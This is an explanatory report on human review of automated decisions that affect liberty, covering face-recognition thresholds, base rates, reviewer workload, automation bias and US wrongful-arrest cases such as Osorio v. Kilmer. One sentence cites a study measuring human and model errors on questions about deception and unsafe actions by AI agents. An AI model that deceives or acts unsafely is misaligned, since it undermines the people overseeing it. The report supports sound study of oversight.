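# Human review of AI decisions that affect liberty: escalation, review time and evidence for action

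## What a human review has to do, and how much time it takes

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks the output of an automated system before anyone acts on it. Police forces use software to compare faces in video with photographs of wanted people, schools use it to look for guns in camera footage, and shops and casinos use it to look for people they have banned. Courts receive scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and AI companies scan conversations for signs that a user is planning violence. In all these settings, the organisation leaves the final decision to a person, sometimes because the law requires it.

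This section covers decisions to arrest people, detain them (whether for a few minutes at the roadside or for months in jail before trial), exclude them from a place or service, or report them to the police. A report doesn't itself restrict anyone's liberty, but it can lead to the other three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, one "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who reviews aggregate performance. Most of this section concerns people in the loop, because an arrest or exclusion happens to one person at a time.

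### From a score to an action

Face recognition shows the sequence most clearly. The software turns each image into a set of numbers called a template, then compares templates to produce a *similarity score*, the algorithm's measure of how alike two faces are. The system declares a match when the score exceeds a *threshold* that somebody has chosen in advance (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*). A score above the threshold raises an *alert*, a signal that a person or event may match what the system is meant to detect. Gun detectors and conversation scanners can work the same way, using a model's estimate instead of a similarity score.

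Whoever sets the threshold for an alert chooses between missing more real threats and producing more *false alerts*, meaning alerts about the wrong person or about an event that did not happen. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson compare the threshold to a control knob in *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (Techdirt, 2026). A low setting catches more real threats but produces more false alerts, and a high setting has the opposite effect. Vendors or agencies usually choose the setting out of public view.

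The risk of a wrong match also depends on how many comparisons the system makes. A passport gate compares one face with one photograph, while a search for an unknown suspect compares one face with a whole database and so needs a higher threshold for the same protection against error. If software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through a million photographs will produce about one wrong match on average. Detectives who start from a still image often receive a *candidate list*, a ranked list of possible matches. It has a face at the top even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

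The *reviewer* then checks the output before anyone acts on it, and can accept or reject the alert. A rejection is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's output. The reviewer can also pass the case to someone with more authority, expertise or information, which is called *escalation*. In the patrol guide of the New York City Police Department (NYPD), the software search is followed by a visual comparison of the faces, a background investigation and a review by a supervisor. Only a face that passes all these steps becomes a "possible match candidate", and the assigned investigator must still find corroborating information elsewhere. Other reviews are much shorter, such as a guard glancing at two pictures on a phone while the customer walks past.

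### How much evidence each action needs

The *evidence threshold* for an action is the amount and kind of evidence that someone must have before taking it. It is unrelated to the threshold inside the software. The thresholds for police and courts can be roughly ranked from lowest to highest, and the American system defines the levels most explicitly.

The lowest level is the *investigative lead*, a reason to look further that gives no power over the person it points to. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy, a face search may generate leads, but by itself it gives officers no basis for a stop, an arrest or a search warrant.

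The next standard, *reasonable suspicion*, permits a brief stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy sheriff ran a truck's number plate, learned from a state database that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and pulled the truck over without checking who was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop. It held that officers need "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting the person they stop, but that this standard "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. Justice Elena Kagan agreed, with a qualification directly relevant to automated alerts. She treated the database result as a first step and thought other facts could dispel the suspicion it raised. She also thought defendants could introduce hit rates, meaning how often such stops find what the officer expected, and that an officer's own hit rate might be low enough to defeat the suspicion.

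An arrest requires *probable cause*, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) as a reasonable ground for belief of guilt, specific to the person arrested and judged on all the circumstances. Officers in that case had found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Court held that they could arrest the front-seat passenger. The Court did not set a one-in-three threshold, and it called the standard incapable of "quantification into percentages". A criminal conviction requires *proof beyond reasonable doubt*, a far more demanding standard that the Court does not apply to arrests.

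The same evidence standard can permit different actions in different jurisdictions. Reasonable suspicion is enough for a roadside stop in Kansas. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it is the standard for arrest and detention, and it must rest on verifiable, objective facts directly linked to criminal activity, according to guidance from the Council of Europe. These standards bind only police and courts. A shop that turns a customer away, or a company that reports a user, sets its own evidence threshold within whatever other law applies.

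A similarity score is on none of these rungs. It measures how alike two images are on a scale that differs between products, so Edakoth and colleagues had to convert the scores of four commercial algorithms into false match rates before they could compare them. A false match rate is the chance that the software will match images of two different people. The officer needs to know the chance that two matched images show different people, which depends on who else was in the crowd or the database. Even a correct match establishes only whose face is in the picture, not whether that person stole anything.

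A decent objection to all this is that American courts already accept alerts from drug dogs, which cannot explain them. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can supply probable cause to search a truck if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests and the defendant can challenge that record. Kagan also wrote that opinion, which rejected a rule that would have required full records of the dog's hits and misses in the field. Goldberg observed in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* that courts keep their unquantified standard even as police rely more on dogs, face recognition and DNA matching. The reasoning in *Harris* does not exclude software. But a face search picks one person out of thousands or millions, while a dog sniffs a single truck. The search's error rate varies with database size, image quality and the threshold,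 so a good test result under one set of conditions carries over poorly to another.

### An invented example: a million faces

The numbers in this example are invented. A million people walk past cameras in a day, and police are looking for 100 of them. The *base rate*, which is the proportion of screened people or events that the system is meant to find, is therefore 1 in 10,000. The system flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. A reviewer then checks every alert, rejecting 80% of the false ones and passing 70% of the true ones.

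| Stage | People police want | Other people | Share who are the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the cameras | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Trigger an alert | 90 | about 100 | 53% |
| Remain after review | 63 | 20 | 24% |

Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, more than half of the alerts are false, because the system checks so many innocent people. Human review helps a good deal, but about a quarter of the cases that remain after it are still wrong. The reviewer's *miss rate*, the share of false alerts that a reviewer wrongly accepts, is 20% here. That figure is plausible, because Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained volunteers did about as well at the strictest setting tested.

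The same calculation in odds shows how much each step contributes. Before any screening, the odds that a given passer-by is wanted are about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies those odds by 9,000 (90% divided by 0.01%), which gives 0.9 to 1. The reviewer's approval multiplies them by 3.5 (70% divided by 20%), which gives a little over 3 to 1. Now suppose that only ten wanted people are in the crowd. With the same scores, threshold and reviewer, about 6 true alerts and 20 false ones are approved, so about three quarters of the people facing action are the wrong people. The reviewer cannot tell from the similarity scores which of these two situations applies.

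The reviewer rejected 27 true alerts along with the 80 false ones, so a quarter of the overrides were mistakes. The system had never flagged another ten people, so together the system and the reviewer missed 37 of the 100. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that the review was careful, just as a low one doesn't prove that the algorithm is good.

Before review, 47% of the alerts are right. The Court's unwillingness to reduce suspicion to a number weighs against treating that as enough for a roadside stop under *Glover*, though it might seem high enough. The 47% also applies only to this crowd, with these 100 people in it.

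### The review budget

Suppose next that a reviewer needs six minutes to check an alert properly, which means opening both images, comparing the features, looking up the person's record and writing down a reason. Checking the 190 alerts then takes 1,140 minutes, or 19 hours. The organisation has two reviewers with six productive hours each per day, or 12 hours in total. Its *review budget*, the staff time available for checking divided by the number of cases, is 720 minutes over 190 alerts, or 3.8 minutes per alert.

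Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general condition as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. In the example, C is 63% of the reviewer time the alerts require.

If the reviewers take the full six minutes per alert, they clear 120 alerts a day and leave 70. By the end of the fifth day, 350 alerts are waiting, nearly three days' work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with queueing theory. Their key quantity is utilisation, the arrival rate times the average staff time per case, divided by capacity. Once it reaches 1, the waiting time grows without bound, and here it is 1.58. Hiring enough staff for exactly 19 hours of review a day would not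 solve the problem, because alerts arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. With four reviewers (24 hours, u = 0.79) that factor is 3.8; at u = 0.95 it is 19. A team that has to answer quickly needs people who are idle some of the time, which is hard to justify in a budget request.

For many alerts, a review that waits in a queue comes too late to affect the outcome. If a guard is warned that a banned customer is at the door, a review the next morning is no use. What happens to the customer depends on whether the guard's default is to act on an unreviewed alert or let it go.

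The reviewers can hurry instead. Naito gives the example of patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours that an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result from theory, finding that a reviewer with a long queue does best to raise the level of apparent risk that triggers a check and to spend less effort on the outputs that still qualify. This is rational for the reviewer, since every minute on one case delays all the others, but it means that scrutiny falls when there are the most errors.

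The organisation can instead raise the system's threshold, which immediately reduces the number of alerts to review but lets more wanted people pass unflagged. The false matches that remain are also harder to spot, because they are the closest lookalikes. Between the loosest and strictest settings that Edakoth and colleagues tested, the reviewers' miss rate rose about two and a half times, but the system let through only about a hundredth as many false matches. Far fewer wrongly matched people therefore reach the end of the process under the strict setting. Edakoth and colleagues present the higher miss rate as a hidden risk of strict settings, and it is one for anyone who relies on the reviewer as the main safeguard.

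Supervisors also have limited time for escalated alerts. If reviewers escalate one alert in five and a supervisor spends fifteen minutes on each, the supervisor needs nine and a half hours a day.

### Why a second look at the same picture adds little

Suppose a second reviewer, with the same skill, checks the 83 cases that the first one passed. If the two make their mistakes independently, only 4 of the 20 false cases pass again, along with 44 true ones, and the share of false cases among those passed falls from 24% to 8%. People who ask for two signatures tend to have this calculation in mind.

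But the 20 false alerts the first reviewer accepted are the ones that looked convincing, so they will tend to convince the second reviewer too. When two reviewers have the same miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the chance that both accept a given false alert is m² + r × m × (1 − m). If m is 0.2 and r is 0.5, that chance is 12%, so 12 of the original 100 false alerts get through. If the same correlation holds for true alerts, 54 of those get through, and 18% of the accepted alerts are false. If r is 1, the second review takes more than eight hours and doesn't change any decisions.

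The same reasoning applies to the first reviewer, who is already a second check on the algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) pointed out that when a strict algorithm makes a false match, the two people usually share features that people also notice. A missed match often has a cause that a person spots at once, such as a mask or an injury. The reviewer is therefore less likely to catch a false match, which can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, than a missed one.

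The overlap between human and machine judgments seems to be moderate in face matching. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reported correlations between human and machine similarity ratings of 0.54 for pairs showing the same person and 0.43 for pairs showing different people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar pattern in breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured errors directly on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. Human errors correlated with a model's errors at about 0.41, while two different models' errors correlated at 0.60. A person is therefore an imperfect check on a model, though a better one than a second model would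 have been in that test.

Information that the algorithm never had breaks the correlation. *Independent corroboration* is evidence that supports a conclusion without deriving from the AI output, such as a bank record that puts the suspect in the shop, or evidence that the suspect's phone was in another state. A witness's identification can be mistaken for independent corroboration when a detective places the top face from a search among five others in a photo line-up and the witness picks it. The identification is not independent, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the culprit.

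Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Their 104 participants studied photographs of a person and then viewed a line-up of six. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced that person with the closest lookalike an algorithm could find. Participants wrongly picked the lookalike about 8% of the time when it came from a database of 500 images, and 20% of the time when it came from one of about 24,000. The study used only eight target faces, all of Black men, so the exact rates may not generalise. The mechanism hardly depends on those rates, though, because a bigger database contains a closer lookalike, and police databases run to many millions of images.

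### Automation bias

Reviewers can also repeat a machine's errors because they have seen its answer. Shi and colleagues found that people working alone correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. People who saw three suggested answers from the same model got 20.6% of those questions right, although their overall accuracy was about the same. The comparison was not randomised, so some of the gap may have other causes.

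*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers two kinds of error that it produces. In what psychologists call errors of commission, people act on incorrect advice, as when a guard ejects the wrong customer because the screen showed a match. In errors of omission, people overlook what the system fails to flag, as when the guard stops watching the door because the camera is supposed to do it. Checking alerts can catch only errors of commission. In the invented example, ten wanted people triggered no alert, so a reviewer working through the queue will never see them, however careful the review.

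People sometimes accept a false alert because the case is hard to judge, rather than because of automation bias. The volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues never saw the algorithm's verdict, yet at the strictest setting they still judged about a fifth of the false matches to be the same person, because the faces looked alike. To separate deference from difficulty, a researcher has to record people's judgements before they see the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes the resulting measure as the rate at which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement.

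*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used that design to test the effect of time pressure. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer and then answered again. They changed their answer more often after two seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after ten (14.8%). When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy at every viewing time, by 44% after two seconds and by 31% after ten. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that the influence of time pressure may depend on the task. The loss of accuracy at ten seconds is more useful for planning a review, because it shows that extra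 viewing time alone did not stop the system's mistakes from misleading people.

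## Arrest warrants based on a face search in the United States

When police apply for an arrest warrant after a face search, more than one person reviews the match. A detective compares the two faces, a judge or magistrate decides whether the written application shows probable cause, and a prosecutor, sometimes with a grand jury, decides whether to bring charges. But the later reviewers depend on the detective's account. If the detective doesn't mention the face search, they can't allow for the ways face searches go wrong. A federal judge in Kentucky confronted this problem in November 2026, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*.

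### From bank footage to a Kentucky jail

*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because they thought his Texas driving licence was fake, and he left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

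A few weeks later Ryan Kilmer, a detective with the Florence police, confirmed that the licence was fake and ran a still from the footage through face recognition software. The software linked the still to a police booking photograph and to a Facebook profile in the name of "Yony Smith Npoles Charon". Kilmer concluded, for reasons that are not in the record, that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the booking photograph. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions all differed.

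Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint. He wrote that he had found the booking photograph using investigative tools and compared it with the video, and that the two men matched. A court issued an arrest warrant based on the complaint, and officers arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, the year of the attempted fraud.) Kentucky had him extradited on two forgery charges, and he was released on bail on 24 January, 15 days after his arrest. A grand jury indicted him in March. On 7 May prosecutors permanently dropped the case because Osorio had shown that he was at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the other man presented the cheque.

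### What the judge decided

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to rule in his favor on the written pleadings alone, before either side had gathered evidence, but Meredith refused.

The warrant was the first obstacle for Osorio, because a warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest. An exception applies when the officer obtained it by making false or misleading statements, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of the application would not show probable cause without them. Meredith found that only the investigative tools and the matching photographs connected Osorio to the bank. Everything else in the complaint described the crime. He wrote that there was "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture"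 of how he arrived at Osorio.

Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. Police cannot arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had cited *Snyder v. United States*, an appeals court decision that an officer's failure to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith found *Snyder* different because nobody in that case alleged that the officer had misled a magistrate, and because the information came from an FBI file, which he thought an officer had better grounds to trust than an AI result.

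The next issue was *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Kilmer argued that Osorio had found no earlier case declaring it unconstitutional to rely only on face recognition. This argument is hard to answer when a technology is new, because courts may not have ruled on it yet. Meredith answered it with older, more general principles. Appeals courts had already held that officers can't base probable cause on unreliable evidence, and that people have a right not to be arrested on recklessly false statements.

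Meredith also thought the violation was obvious enough to need no precedent. According to Diario Judicial, he drew a comparison with a detective who walks down a street consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by. When the toy gives a favourable answer for the second person, the detective applies for a warrant, citing "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question.

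The comparison understates the software's value, since its results do carry information about who is in the picture. A good search can greatly raise the probability that a candidate is the person pictured and still fall short of probable cause, because it started from so many people. But Osorio's claim doesn't depend on how good the software is. On the pleaded facts, Kilmer had two photographs of men who looked different, and he did not tell the court how he had obtained one of them.

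Those facts are still only allegations. Meredith had to take them as true at this stage, and he noted that the evidence might show there was more to the investigation, in which case Kilmer could still obtain immunity. A federal trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and this one leaves open at least two practical questions: how much corroboration would have been enough, and what happens when a detective openly tells the court that a face search is the only evidence and the court signs the warrant anyway. In that second case nobody would have misled the court, so a plaintiff could not get around the warrant the way Osorio did.

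### Searches that never reach the judge

Florence's written policy treated face recognition results as leads that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Many American departments, including the NYPD, have some version of this "investigative lead only" rule. Meredith counted the policy against Kilmer because it contained a warning not to rely on the software alone, but the policy did not prevent the arrest.

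Such a rule may even encourage officers to keep quiet about the search. If a result is "not evidence", a detective can conclude that it doesn't belong in a warrant application. Something like this may have happened in Cleveland, where a detective obtained a warrant to search the apartment of Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, after a face search on video from a shop. Tolbert's lawyer said that the affidavit did not really disclose the search, and that the results carried a disclaimer against using them in any court filing, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. The trial court suppressed the evidence from the apartment. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, an appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back because the trial court had made no findings on whether the affidavit contained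 intentionally false statements. A detective accused of making such statements could reply that the disclaimer seemed to require leaving the search out.

Private companies also run face searches and pass the results to police. In 2021 a bank investigator told police in Montgomery County, Maryland, that face recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams as the woman making fraudulent withdrawals. Williams lived in Oklahoma and said she had never been to Maryland until police flew her there. She had several convictions for writing bad cheques, and an officer told her it was "very obvious" that she was the woman in the pictures. The police did not mention face recognition when they sought charges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*. Three counties charged her, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. By the time she learned about the search, years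 later, the deadline for suing had passed.

The force in Anne Arundel County, one of the three, declined to discuss her case. It said that it corroborates outside tips before applying for charges, and that an independent judicial officer reviews every charge for probable cause. That officer can question a face match only if the application mentions it.

Departments can also avoid their own rules by having someone else do the search. New York police may search only arrest and parole photographs, but a detective got a fire marshal to search for a protester with Clearview AI. Clearview holds billions of pictures scraped from social media and other websites. A judge later dismissed the case and found that these steps violated NYPD policy, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

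### Angela Lipps: one match, two police departments

Two neighbouring police forces in North Dakota made different decisions about the same face match. A woman with false identification had been stealing money from banks around Fargo and West Fargo. The West Fargo police ran a search on Clearview, which returned a picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. They had nothing to corroborate the match and declined to act on it. The result also went to the Fargo police, where a detective, Lucas Heck, obtained a nationwide warrant for her arrest.

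US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting. According to her defence lawyer, Jay Greenwood, she told the authorities from the start that she had never been to North Dakota or on an aeroplane. Greenwood told Fox News (*Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*) that detectives had looked at her social media pages after the match and done no other investigation before her arrest. He later produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and car.

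Lipps is suing Fargo and Heck for $10 million. She alleges in her complaint that she did not resemble the woman in the footage and that no bank witness had identified her. Accounts differ on which picture went into the search. Greenwood describes poor stills from overhead security cameras, while Wendela's account of the complaint, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, ties the match to a fake ID that the thief used. If the second version is right, the software could have correctly matched the face on the card and still led police to the wrong woman, because a thief can put somebody else's picture on a fake ID.

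The city and Heck concede that the arrest may have been a mistake but deny that they broke the law. In their answer to the suit, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified, failed to investigate further or misrepresented the results to the court. They say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods, and they claim immunity. They also acknowledge that the Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

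Fargo also disputes some of the responsibility for her time in jail. Its police chief said that Tennessee had held Lipps on a probation violation, and that North Dakota did not hear that she had waived extradition until 20 October, 14 weeks after her arrest. Even on that account, she spent another two months in custody before the bank records led to her release.

### The checks that could have cleared Robert Dillon

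Police appear to have had enough time to investigate further before most of these arrests. More than four months passed between the attempted fraud in Florence and Osorio's arrest. In Robert Dillon's case, nine months passed, and his lawsuit lists steps police could have taken in that time.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. According to the suit, an officer photographed the security footage off a screen with his phone, which produced dim, low-resolution images of a face turned partly away. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, compared them with jail booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match. Weeks later he sent them to other agencies, and an investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the face search that returned Dillon. A police report described the result as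 a 93% match. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Deputies arrested him there in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer produced evidence that Dillon had been at work.

Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes the other leads, based on the lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed on the man's behalf in June 2026.

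| Check | What it could have shown | What police did, according to the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Number-plate readers | Whether Dillon's cars were in the area | Searched, and found no sign of them within 48 hours of the incident |
| Mobile order and payment records | Who ordered the food that the suspect collected | Never requested them |
| Footage of earlier visits | A clearer face, or another transaction to trace | Never looked for it |
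| Phone location records | Whether Dillon's phone was in Fort Myers | Never sought them |

Some of these checks are more useful than others. An empty plate search is weak evidence of innocence, because a man can travel in someone else's car. The order records were the best lead, since they might have identified the culprit without anyone having to guess from a face. The restaurant's manager had also recognised the man as a regular customer, which a suspect from the other end of the state was unlikely to be.

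In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain phone location data from a technology company, as Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) explains. Police therefore generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, and an uncorroborated face match doesn't supply it. If someone asks, an innocent suspect can remove the need for a warrant by agreeing to hand over the records.

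The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer treated the software's output as a near-certain identification and left critical evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. ACLU of Florida points to the distance, Dillon's statement to police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and the plate search that found nothing. If a court accepts this, the case is worse than *Osorio* in one respect, because the police had done a check and did not tell the judge the result.

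Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, told a local television station that he would throw out any officer who brought him a face match as probable cause. "There better be a lot more that goes along with that," he said.

### What counts as corroboration

One way to test whether evidence is independent of the face search is to ask whether it would have looked much the same if the software had returned a different lookalike. If so, it isn't independent. A detective's opinion that the two faces match fails this test, because everyone near the top of the candidate list looks something like the suspect. That opinion was Kilmer's only check, and by Greenwood's account, Heck's look at social media added little more. An order record in Dillon's name would pass, since nobody else on the list would have had one.

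A criminal record adds little independent support to a match from a search of booking photographs, because everyone the search can return has been arrested before. Kimberlee Williams's convictions for bad cheques were slightly more specific, but many thousands of people have similar convictions, and hers were not evidence that she had been in Maryland.

Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposes that the law require corroboration before police can arrest anyone based on a face search or a similar trawl through a large database. Fan would also require notice and disclosure before trial, so that the defence learns about the search in time to challenge it.

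After a face search, police often show a witness a photo line-up that includes the software's candidate. If the witness picks the candidate, that is not independent evidence, because the software chose that person for looking like the culprit. The ACLU argues in the Dillon suit that the "fillers", the other people in the line-up, add to the problem because police choose them for resembling the candidate rather than the culprit. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to be the person in the line-up who looks most like the face the witness remembers.

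The line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how strongly a witness's pick then points to guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time when he is there. A pick would multiply the odds of guilt by 7.5 at the 8% rate of wrong picks found with the small database, but only by 3 at the 20% rate found with the larger one. With the larger database, a candidate who started with a 10% chance of being the culprit would rise to 25%. A jury or magistrate told that the victim identified the suspect is likely to assume a much higher chance.

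Real line-ups can be worse than experimental ones. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in the St. Louis area after a face search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The victim of the assault had a brain injury and repeatedly told police that he couldn't remember his attackers. Eight months later, officers showed him six photographs. Body camera footage shows that he first favoured another man, then wavered, and chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. A judge suppressed the identification in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. Gatlin has since added Amazon's cloud company to his lawsuit as the supplier of the software. The company replied that its terms forbid police to use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it doesn't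 know how the St. Louis police used it.

In Jacksonville, face recognition gave the sheriff's office an 85% match between a man who had sold a stolen car and Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and whose time cards recorded him at work during the sale. Richardson spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that police showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Both men identified Richardson, but the second identification may add little evidence because the same resemblance could have misled them both.

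A line-up can greatly help an officer who is sued over an arrest. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a face search and a line-up in which the victim picked her photograph. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in her case that an identification resting solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of any evidence that would have ruled her out.

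Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal appeals circuit, so Levy and Meredith applied the same precedents. Their rulings are compatible, because Kilmer allegedly had nothing beyond the match and the Detroit officer had a witness. Together, though, the rulings give police departments an unfortunate incentive to add a line-up that improves their evidence only slightly, because doing so can considerably improve their legal position.

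### Detroit's rules and the New Jersey bill

Detroit had by then accepted rules that cover this situation, as a result of an earlier arrest. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes that arrest. In January 2020 officers took Robert Williams from his home in front of his family, held him overnight and then showed him two images from a boutique's security footage. He told them he was not the man. A security contractor had picked Williams from a line-up, but had seen the thief only on video.

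Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely on a face search result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may put a person identified by a face search in a line-up only if they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The department also agreed to train its officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

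These rules are stronger than an ordinary "lead only" policy because detectives must find other evidence before holding a line-up, so they can't use the line-up as a substitute for it. On the facts reported, the rule would have prevented the arrests of Richardson, Gatlin and Osorio if the detectives had obeyed it. Insurance Journal reported in 2025 that Detroit had changed how it uses face recognition because of Woodruff's arrest and another case. To show whether detectives comply, the city would have to publish the number of warrant applications that followed a face search and the other evidence in each.

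A settlement covers only one city, while a state law would cover departments that, like Fargo's, have no policy of their own. A state law would also apply before an arrest, whereas a ruling like Meredith's helps people only after they have been jailed and found a lawyer. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, and lawmakers were still considering it in November 2026, according to ID Tech.

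### The case for leads, and the missing denominator

Police have a good argument for using face searches, because most investigations of minor crime otherwise go nowhere. Robert Swanson, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of 15,000 people, told News 5 Cleveland that identifications that used to take weeks or months, if they came at all, now take minutes. He said the search is "just to give us direction". In one of his examples, officers ran a search for a man who had stolen headsets from a shop and compared the results with a driving licence photograph. They arrested him on a warrant two weeks later, after he returned to the shop in the same clothes.

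The return visit shows how a lead is supposed to work, because the clothes connected the man to the theft independently of the software. A lead can also be useful when it is probably wrong. If a candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being the thief and a call to his employer can rule him out, the call is worth making. If he is innocent, the detective wastes an afternoon and the candidate may never hear about it.

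Nobody knows how often a face search leads to a wrongful arrest. Kimberlee Williams was the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list of people wrongfully arrested after a false match, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. By June 2026, before the *Osorio* ruling, the ACLU had identified at least 15 such arrests since 2019. For comparison, Middleburg Heights ran 1,377 searches in 2025, and Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, ran 975 in about six months for 158 police agencies. The NYPD used face recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019.

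The right denominator for an error rate is the number of arrests that followed a face search, which police forces do not routinely publish. Dividing the first number by the others does not show that errors are extremely rare, because Swanson says that officers may run several searches in one case, and many searches lead to no arrest.

The count of 15 is also too low, by an unknown amount. The list includes a wrongful arrest only if the defendant can prove innocence and somebody discovers the face search. Osorio, Lipps, Dillon, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and most of them had work or bank records to show where they were. Someone who lives a few streets away and was home alone that evening would find it much harder to prove a mistake, and may take a plea bargain without learning that the case began with a face search.

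## How well people catch false face matches

Police forces do not routinely publish the outcomes of their face searches, so most of the evidence on reviewers' mistakes comes from experiments. In a large 2026 experiment, Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had matched, most of them wrongly, and asked whether each pair showed the same person.

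### Fewer false matches, but harder ones

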